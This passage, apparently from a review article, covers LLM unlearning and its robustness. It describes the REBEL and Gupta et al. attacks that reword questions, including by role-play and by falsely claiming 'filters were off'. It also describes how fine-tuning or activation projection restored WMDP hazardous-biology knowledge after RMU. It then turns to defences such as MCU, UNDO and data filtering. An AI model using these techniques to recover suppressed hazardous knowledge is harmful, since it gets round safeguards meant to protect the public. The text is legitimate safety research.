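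RULE samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds any leaking answers to the forget set, and repeats, much as BS-S does. It cut the leak rate after 128 answers to 4.1%. This is excellent if the developer wants to keep the facts from appearing at all. But a model retrained without the facts guessed right 15 times as often, so RULE suppresses them more than never teaching them would. This is the suppression-scope dilemma that Cong and colleagues describe.

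### Searching for a better question

Someone trying to recover a fact can reword the question as well as repeat it. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates this rewording with a process modelled on evolution. One language model, the hacker, writes many versions of a question. The unlearned model answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the hidden fact it reveals. The hacker then rewrites the versions that scored highest, and the process repeats.

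For each forgotten fact, the hacker starts with 1,500 versions and keeps the best 20. It then runs up to four more rounds, stopping early if it succeeds, for a maximum of 4,220 versions. It drastically changes versions that score 0.3 or less, develops the idea behind those that score between 0.3 and 0.8, and only polishes the wording of those that score above 0.8.

The table below gives the share of facts recovered on TOFU with a 10% forget set. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and IdkDPO trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know".

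| Method | Original question | Best of 1,000 answers | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| IdkDPO | 0.00% | 4.75% | 22.00% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% |
| GradDiff | 0.00% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

REBEL recovered more from every method than repeated sampling did, but it made about four times as many attempts. Some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts rather than better questions.

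A more serious problem is that the hacker has the hidden answer when it writes its questions. Suppose the fact is that an invented author writes Star Wars stories. A question that mentions galaxies and space battles would lead many models to output "Star Wars", even if they were never trained on facts about the author. Feng and colleagues raised the same objection to optimised strings. The main results don't include a model retrained without the facts about these authors, so we can't separate recovered facts from guesses and hints. Running the same search on such a model would show how many of the 60% were really recoveries.

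The concern is greater for multiple-choice tests. On 100 questions about hazardous biology, REBEL raised the accuracy of one unlearned model from 32% to 93%, where guessing would give 25%. REBEL searches for a prompt that makes the model favour the correct letter. It may find one even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, if the model's choice of letter varies with the wording. It reached only 31% with GradDiff and 33% with SimNPO. A good control would be to search for prompts that make the model choose a particular wrong answer, and see how often that works.

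Despite these doubts, REBEL shows that ordinary scores poorly predict how a model will respond to a determined questioner. NPO and SimNPO had nearly the same scores on the biology test before the attack, but REBEL recovered far more from NPO. On TOFU, it recovered far more from SimNPO.

### Where the figure of 84.3% comes from

In late 2026, a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst drew attention to this kind of attack. The paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from August. Microsoft Research published a blog post about it, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), on 30 November. eSecurity Planet then reported in *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) that the researchers had recovered forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 3B on all of TOFU's invented authors,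 then applied six ways of suppressing some of them.

Two of these methods changed only the prompt, not the weights. They matched a retrained model poorly, and the match got worse as the number of forgotten authors grew, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the other four: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO trains the model to prefer a plausible alternative answer. The attacks used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors.

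The attack followed REBEL's design, with a hacker model that rewrote failed prompts and tried again. The prompts came in eight styles. They asked the model to play a role, claimed that its filters were off, stressed that the question was important, put it hypothetically, offered multiple choices, asked for step-by-step reasoning, presented an unfinished text to complete, or asked the question almost plainly, with a request for a full factual answer. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

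| Method | Forget quality | Average success rate | Least successful style | Most successful style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

The 84.3% for RMU is an average over the eight styles, in which 270 of 320 replies scored above 0.2. It doesn't mean that the researchers recovered 84.3% of the facts in full. Before the attack, RMU had also matched the retrained model less well than any other method.

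The judge's scores are hard to trust. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. One of the other three replies listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this reply 0.739, higher than the 0.646 it gave to a reply that correctly named the author's prize.

The three RMU replies in this check are especially weak evidence of recovery, because none contains a fact that the model must have remembered. Two described a novelist as a writer on computer programming, and the judge counted one of them as a leak. The third vaguely described how an author's LGBTQ+ identity had influenced his work, but the question had already mentioned that identity. Three replies that weren't chosen at random can't show how many of the 270 successes were real.

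The evidence is better for the other methods. After AltPO, the model reproduced the original answer about an author winning the Prix Goncourt almost word for word. After NPO, it did the same with a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. Neither prompt contained the answer, and nobody would guess such a sentence, so these models clearly kept at least some of what unlearning was supposed to remove.

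The paper's main example is less convincing. After SimNPO, the model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but it could have guessed this from the name alone.

Gupta and colleagues compare their results with a success rate of 87.5% for "the unprotected base model". They presumably mean the model trained on all the authors, before any unlearning. But elsewhere they use "base" for Llama before it was trained on TOFU. If they mean that here too, 87.5% would be the score of a model with no information about these authors, and the attack would show almost nothing. Either way, they don't report the success rate of the same attack on a retrained model, although they used such a model to calculate forget quality. Reisizadeh and colleagues did run their test on a retrained model, which makes their results easier to interpret.

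The attacks may also explain less of the contrast between high forget quality and high success rates than they seem to. Forget quality is a statistical comparison, and with only 40 questions it can easily miss a real difference. The nearly plain questions succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, about as often as the more elaborate prompts. Testing the unaltered questions with the same judge would show how much the attacks added.

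When the researchers asked the questions in seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) shared enough wording with the correct answer to count as leaks. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. This test used a different measure from the attacks. There is also no figure for the original model, so the low rates could mean either that the facts were inaccessible in those languages or that even the original model couldn't have given them.

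### Facts that a model can work out

A model may also infer a forgotten fact from others that the developer meant to keep. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied this with real encyclopedic facts, in a different paper also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They found that a model could often use related knowledge to infer a fact that seemed to be gone, even when it wasn't very confident of that knowledge.

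They treat this as a weakness of unlearning, and someone whose private details are at stake would agree. But a model retrained without the fact could also infer it from related knowledge. As with the Eiffel Tower, the developer has to decide whether to remove that knowledge too.

Harry Potter is a difficult case because so much of a model's information about him comes from outside the books, and nobody has a version of Llama 2 trained without them. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) instead uses ICLM-7B, whose original training didn't include the series, as a reference for how well the series has been removed from other models. The paper's attack counts as successful if a model produces even one correct reference to Harry Potter. ICLM-7B could plausibly do that too, if its training data included reviews of the films.

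## Hazardous knowledge that returns after further training

Incomplete unlearning does little harm when the target is Harry Potter, but it is more dangerous when the target is knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. The danger is greater if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Much of the research on this problem uses the benchmark and unlearning method introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

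### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so it gets a score even if it would have refused the question or written nonsense.

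A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so academics and consultants wrote the WMDP benchmark's questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. WMDP is therefore an indirect measure, based on the assumption that a model without this related knowledge won't have the dangerous knowledge either.

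Li and colleagues tested this assumption with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

### How RMU works

Their method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which already appeared in several of the tests above. It starts with a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. On text from the forget set, training pushes each token's activation at one chosen layer towards c × u, where the number c sets the length. On text from the retain set, training keeps the activations close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

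L = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − cu‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h_frozen(t)‖²,

where h(t) is the activation for token t and α sets the weight of the second part.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the destination is (6, 8). A token in a hazardous text with the activation (1, 2) contributes 5² + 6² = 61 to the first part of the loss, and training lowers this by moving the activation towards (6, 8). If the same change in the weights moves an ordinary token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance is only 0.01, but Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr, so the shift adds 12 to the loss. Training therefore favours changes that move the activations of hazardous text a long way and those of ordinary text very little.

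RMU changes the weights of only the chosen layer (the seventh in Zephyr) and the two before it. Later layers keep their weights, but on hazardous text they now receive a large, meaningless vector that they can't process, so the model writes gibberish.

This redirects activations inside the network toward a target that doesn't represent any concept. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations longer, and that a random direction worked just as well.

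As with the anchors for image generators, though, a developer can choose where to send the suppressed concept, and that choice can affect the model's other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one representing truthfulness. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, another small open model, still unlearned the WMDP material, and they also gave more truthful answers on a separate test of unrelated questions.

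### Near chance on biology

The first results looked very good. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly, and guessing at random would give 25%. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, including the last three in the table. Yi-34B is a larger open model.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | After RMU | Yi-34B | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
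| WMDP computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

After RMU, Zephyr lost most of its advantage over guessing on hazardous biology questions but only one point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. None of the three older methods in the comparison came close to matching this. The one that suppressed biology best still left accuracy on the biology questions at 43.8%, and it lowered MMLU to 51.2%. It also reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU.

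Li and colleagues concluded that unlearning could be a practical way to reduce misuse. They also argued that RMU does more than hide knowledge, because probes trained to read the right answers from the activations did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for adversarial text supported this claim. The search overcame the original Yi model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, the search covered only one question from each of the two subjects.

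The same paper also contains evidence for the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a method that changes only three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it. When they trained an unlearned model on the forget set for computer security, its score recovered. They didn't count this as a failure because they were considering companies that keep their weights private and could repeat the unlearning after any further training. Repeating it wouldn't protect a model whose weights have been published.

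RMU also damaged neighbouring subjects. Virology scores fell to chance in both models, although a developer would presumably want to keep introductory virology for students and doctors. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave the method little information to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Li and colleagues had collected a retain set of ordinary biology papers, but RMU worked better without it, apparently because training on similar material brought back some of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. They suggested that companies could give approved researchers access to the original model.

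### What ten unrelated examples restored

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU. They compared it with two other versions of Zephyr, one they had trained with NPO and one they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. The refusing model is a useful comparison because ordinary refusal training isn't supposed to remove knowledge. Before any of this training, Zephyr scored 64.4% on WMDP biology in their tests.

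| Biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt at recovery | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After training on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| With certain directions projected out | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With an optimised string before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

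After training on the ten unrelated examples, the RMU model regained 31.7 of the 34.5 points it had lost. Those examples came from a retain set that excludes the hazardous topics, so they can't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about those topics. Nearly all of the knowledge that the benchmark measures must have remained in the weights.

The projection result is even more direct because it involved no training. At each layer, Łucki and colleagues removed from the activations the direction that best distinguished the unlearned model from the original. This returned the RMU model's score to its original level. The result fits how RMU works, since it adds a large vector and leaves the later layers unchanged.

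It probably also explains why probes found so little. While the meaningless vector is present, the later layers can't compute the answer, so the activations don't contain it, even though the weights could still produce it. When Łucki and colleagues read an answer from each layer, accuracy never exceeded 31.8% for the RMU model, compared with 48.2% for the refusing model. RMU therefore looked more thorough in tests of the activations, but the RMU model recovered more knowledge after a little training.

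Feng and colleagues objected that an optimised string may contain the answers. That objection is weaker here, because Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on only six questions and it raised the score on the whole test.

The NPO model recovered least. Łucki and colleagues suggest that NPO may remove some knowledge from the weights. General damage to the model could explain part of the difference, since NPO had lowered its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. Even after NPO, training on ten unrelated examples restored about two-thirds of the lost biology score.

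Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method that aims to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. They point out that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas privacy law may require removal. That may be reasonable for a model behind a company's interface, but suppression gives very little protection when anyone can download the model, because further training on ten ordinary examples can bring the knowledge back.

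### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Łucki and colleagues avoided reteaching the target material by training on unrelated text. Deeb and Roger trained on part of the target material, but used facts that were independent of one another, so that learning some would not reveal the others. They randomly split the facts into a training group T and a test group V, applied unlearning to both, and then trained on T alone.

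For example, T might include the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975), and V the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Knowing the first date doesn't help anyone guess the second, so if training on T makes the model answer correctly about Pac-Man, the date must already have been in the weights. Training on T can restore V because unlearning suppressed both groups in the same way, so reversing the suppression for one tends to reverse it for the other.

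This design also allows much more training than an ordinary relearning test. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. In an ordinary test, that much training might teach the model the answers.

Deeb and Roger first had to filter WMDP because some questions repeated the same fact and others tested a skill, such as working out what a piece of code does. Their deliberately strict filter kept 785 of the 3,260 biology and computer security questions. They also applied unlearning to plain sentences but tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method had to suppress the fact itself and not just one wording of it.

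The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original model's accuracy on V, after both models receive the same training. It was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. These results cover WMDP, dates of historical events and general knowledge, all of which the model (mainly Llama 3 8B) had learned in its original training.

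A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because it also counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one reaches 57%, which is 88% of the original score. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 32 of the original's 40 points above chance. That is 80%, which is still most of what the original model knew.

Even unlearning strong enough to make a model almost useless can leave the targeted knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material they wanted the model to retain fell to 25%, but training on T still brought back most of the dates.

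They also checked whether the test could detect hidden knowledge. They deliberately hid some invented birthdays in a model's lower layers, much as Kaleem later did with birth cities, while preserving others of the same kind. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%. This supports the test, although their artificial way of hiding the birthdays may differ from what unlearning normally does.

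When they taught the birthdays to the whole model by fine-tuning, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rate for the other two methods was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning leaves shallower traces than the original training does. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also use fine-tuning to teach invented facts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

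That exception rests on a single dataset, and a mistake in the data initially hid it. In the first version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on T recovered the suppressed information. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to correct the duplicates, and the result changed. The test also can't cover an ability such as programming, which is hard to divide into parts so that learning one doesn't help a model learn the others.

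### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this rapid recovery. A model's activations on the forget set form a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first few directions, which the researchers call dominant components, account for most of the variation. They argue that these carry what many texts have in common, while the minor components carry details specific to particular texts.

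They followed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B through unlearning and retraining. Let h_o be an activation in the original model, h_u the same activation after unlearning, and h_r after retraining. For the component with direction v_k, the recovery ratio is

[(h_u − h_r) · v_k] ÷ [(h_u − h_o) · v_k],

which is the share of the change that retraining reversed. If unlearning moved an activation by 10 units along a dominant component and retraining moved it back by 9, the ratio is 90%.

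Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The smaller changes along minor components were more durable.

Xiao and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the recovery ratio after n steps of retraining:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−aσ_k²n),

where σ_k² is the variation along component k and a is a constant. Suppose aσ_k² is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one. After three steps, the ratio is 95% for the dominant component and 3% for the minor one. But after 300 steps the minor component would also reach 95%. By this formula, changing the minor components delays recovery without preventing it. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that training updates along minor components tend to cancel one another out, so that even unlimited training can't reliably restore them. Both arguments treat the network's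 response to training as roughly linear, which may not hold for larger changes.

Their defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from each activation before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · v_k)v_k.

The sum covers the K largest directions, counting the average activation as one of them. This is the same operation as projection in a running model, but here it only affects how the training loss is calculated. The aim is for training to lower the loss through the minor components instead of the dominant ones.

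Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that trains parts of the network to produce activations at right angles to their original ones. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table shows WMDP biology scores before and after retraining with Deeb and Roger's procedure.

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining |
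|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

With the last combination, the model was still close to chance on hazardous biology after retraining, and it had lost less than one point of general knowledge. But MCU made little difference without CIR. For MLP Breaking, CIR alone lowered the score after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%, and adding MCU lowered it by another three points. CIR therefore accounts for most of the defence. Its success is still consistent with the geometric explanation, because CIR also avoids the dominant components.

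A more direct test of the explanation is to remove the same number of directions each time and vary which ones. When Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant components from the loss, the biology score after retraining was 26.4%, compared with 29.3% when they removed components from the middle of the ranking and 29.7% when they removed random directions. The corresponding scores for computer security were 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%. So it matters which directions MCU removes, though the differences are modest.

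With two directions removed, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, worse than without MCU, but with four it was 24.3%. The theory doesn't explain such a large difference, and random variation between training runs may account for some of it.

Xiao and colleagues also emphasise how much the score rises during retraining. In computer security, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut that rise from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of this reduction came from a higher score before retraining, which was 25.9% with MCU and 20.2% without it. A score of 20.2% is below chance, so the model without MCU may have been avoiding right answers that it could still recognise.

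MCU also reduced recovery in two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreak prompts or rounding the weights, which had exposed suppressed knowledge in other models. MCU was designed to resist retraining, and it may still fail those tests.

### Distilling the model into a fresh network

MCU tries to change the original network more durably, whereas Lee and colleagues proposed discarding the old weights. Their experiment with Korean had shown that a randomly initialised network can copy a model's behaviour without acquiring its hidden knowledge. To apply this to unlearning, a developer first suppresses the target knowledge in a model with an ordinary method, then trains a new network to reproduce that model's outputs, a process called distillation.

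The new network never receives the unlearned model's weights, so it can't inherit knowledge that remains in them but doesn't appear in the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that the new network was much harder to retrain than the unlearned model it had copied. The method still depends on how well the unlearning worked. If a fact still appears in paraphrased form in the unlearned model's outputs, the new network can learn it. The new network would also copy any damage to related subjects, such as virology.

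The main drawback of distillation is the cost of training a network from scratch, which cancels much of the saving that makes unlearning attractive. A developer who can afford it might also consider filtering the hazardous text out of the original training data and training a new model on the rest.

Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model by adding random noise to its weights, then repairs it by training it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the damage. They measured robustness on a scale between ordinary unlearning and training on filtered data:

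robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is each model's performance on the suppressed material after an attempt to retrain it. If the ordinary unlearned model regains a score of 60%, the filtered model reaches 30% and the UNDO model reaches 40%, robustness is (40 − 60) ÷ (30 − 60), or about 0.67.

They found that developers can trade computation for robustness by varying how much they damage and repair the model. This makes UNDO more practical than full distillation, but making a model nearly as resistant as one trained on filtered data still takes much more training than ordinary unlearning.

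### From test scores to real capability

A simple calculation helps in reading the WMDP scores. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its score is s + (1 − s)/4, so

s = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%.

By this measure, Zephyr could originally answer 52% of the biology questions without guessing. This fell to 8% after unlearning with RMU, then rose to 49% when Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU model on ten unrelated examples. These figures are rough, because a model can often rule out one or two options even when it can't identify the right one.

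Low scores can make a model look safer than it is. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable if the model never learned the material, but it fails if the knowledge was only suppressed. The RMU model scored 29.9%, but with the same weights it scored 64.7% when Łucki and colleagues projected out the directions associated with unlearning.

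High scores can also exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues warn that a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is also easier than producing it unprompted. When Łucki and colleagues put an optimised string before the questions, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that restored the highest multiple-choice scores didn't necessarily restore usable writing. A model recovered by fine-tuning might write better than one recovered by an optimised string, but its multiple-choice score can't show whether it does.

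Li and colleagues also claim to have shown that models with lower WMDP scores are less able to help with malicious use. Their evidence is the test on the 122 private questions. Those questions cover more sensitive material but are still multiple-choice, so they measure knowledge of facts rather than the ability to help someone carry out a project. Measuring that ability would require longer tasks, or experiments in which people work with the original, unlearned and retrained models under safe conditions.

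The recovered scores are much better evidence about whether the knowledge was removed than about whether the model is dangerous. A model that regains 30 points after training on ten unrelated examples must have kept much of what the developer tried to remove, even if it could never have helped anyone build a weapon.

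## Models never taught the hazardous material

A developer can avoid unlearning altogether by removing hazardous text from the data before training. A model that never learned a concept has no hidden knowledge of it, so filtering is the natural comparison for every method that suppresses a concept after training. It produces the retrained reference model that most unlearning studies lack. But no filter catches everything, and anyone with the weights can still train the model on the omitted material.

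### How a filter works and what it misses

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep a language model from learning the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They used another language model to list the technical terms in 15,231 papers on hazardous topics, then pruned the list to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A document with at least two of these terms counts as suspect. The strong version of the filter deletes every suspect document, about 8% of the web pages in the main training set. The weak version does the same for most of training, but in the final stage it sends suspect documents to a small classifier and keeps those classified as harmless. Even using the classifier throughout would have added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

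On a set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The false alarms deprived the model of some ordinary biology, but the misses matter more for safety. If a training set contained a million relevant documents, a filter that missed 2% would let 20,000 through, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget set for biology. The true miss rate could also be higher than 2%, because the blocklist had already flagged the web pages in the test, so the test left out relevant pages that used other words.

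Anthropic's researchers also found that a filter can do better in a test than in practice. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, was the most accurate, slightly ahead of a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. But when they used Claude to check the smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained without a filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

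Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. In their tests on medical knowledge, this reduced the target ability just as much and did less damage to other abilities.

### How much the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. Guessing would score 25% in each column.

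| Training data | All WMDP biology questions | Harder-to-guess questions | Answers rated one at a time | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

A model can answer many WMDP questions from the answer options alone. Three other language models all picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question. The second column excludes those 405. For the third column, the model being tested rated each option without seeing the others, so it couldn't compare them for clues. On that test, the model trained with the strong filter did no better than guessing.

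In the first column, a model that had hardly seen the material scored about 40%, whereas Zephyr scored about 30% after RMU. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it suggests that a model without this knowledge would still score well above 25%, since it can use clues in the wording. RMU seems to have disrupted the ability to use those clues too.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so there was little knowledge for the filter to prevent. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

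### Supplying the missing material

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on WMDP's forget set. That set includes papers that the question writers used as sources, so the attack supplied much of what the filter had withheld. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as models could resist when protected by existing methods applied after training.

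The main method they compared was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to send its activations on hazardous text in a different direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, much as ten unrelated examples had undone RMU. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not change their hazardous knowledge. We would expect this difference if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it.

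The 10,000 steps were the largest attack the researchers tried, not the point at which the knowledge returned. They acknowledge that this is little training in absolute terms, since someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Fine-tuning can also raise a score without teaching the right facts. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect the texts made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

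An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, then gave the filtered models each question together with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could still understand biology texts, even though they lacked the facts. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented them from using the abstracts, but none of the tested defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

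O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a paper to give a model could also read it, so the model may add little. That argument weakens as models improve, because a capable model could explain the papers to a beginner or combine several into a plan.

### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

Filtering the training data produces a model without the hazardous knowledge, but a vaccine laboratory might need a version that has it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained one network that could serve as either version. They tested the method by removing biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia.

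They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When they trained the model on an article labelled as biology, the whole network predicted the text, but only the reserved weights changed. They switched the reserved part off for some of the other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles, which had no reliable label. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

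This method can handle some of the documents a filter would miss. Once the reserved weights have learned some biology, unlabelled biology articles tend to change those weights more than the others. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller model, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. After training on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish and removing the reserved weights, the remaining weights held about as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

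They also tested relearning, by training each Wikipedia model on biology until it matched a model that had learned biology normally.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out | 92 million |
| Reserved weights deleted | 92 million |

The RMU model relearned biology about seven times as fast as the filtered models, which had never trained on biology articles, so it must have kept much of what it had learned. The model with deleted weights had no such advantage. Its general ability was slightly lower than that of the filtered models, which could also slow its relearning, but when compared at equal general ability, it still recovered much like a filtered model in the later stages.

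Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a removable module for each subject to every layer, so that the layer's output became

h_out = E_core(h) + Σ m_i E_i(h).

E_core is the general part of the layer, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 to keep that module or 0 to remove it. The four modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and each can be kept or removed, so one training run gives 16 possible models.

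In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half the data had no labels, removing the module worked better. In that case, the modular model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. Both figures are well above zero, partly because general knowledge of language helps a model predict text about any subject.

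Roland and colleagues used a much milder test of durability than O'Brien and colleagues did. They fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens per subject. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any production model, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for AI models of biology, whose developers typically publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how effective and durable this safeguard is. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting amino acids that researchers have hidden. Biologists can use such models to predict the effects of mutations.

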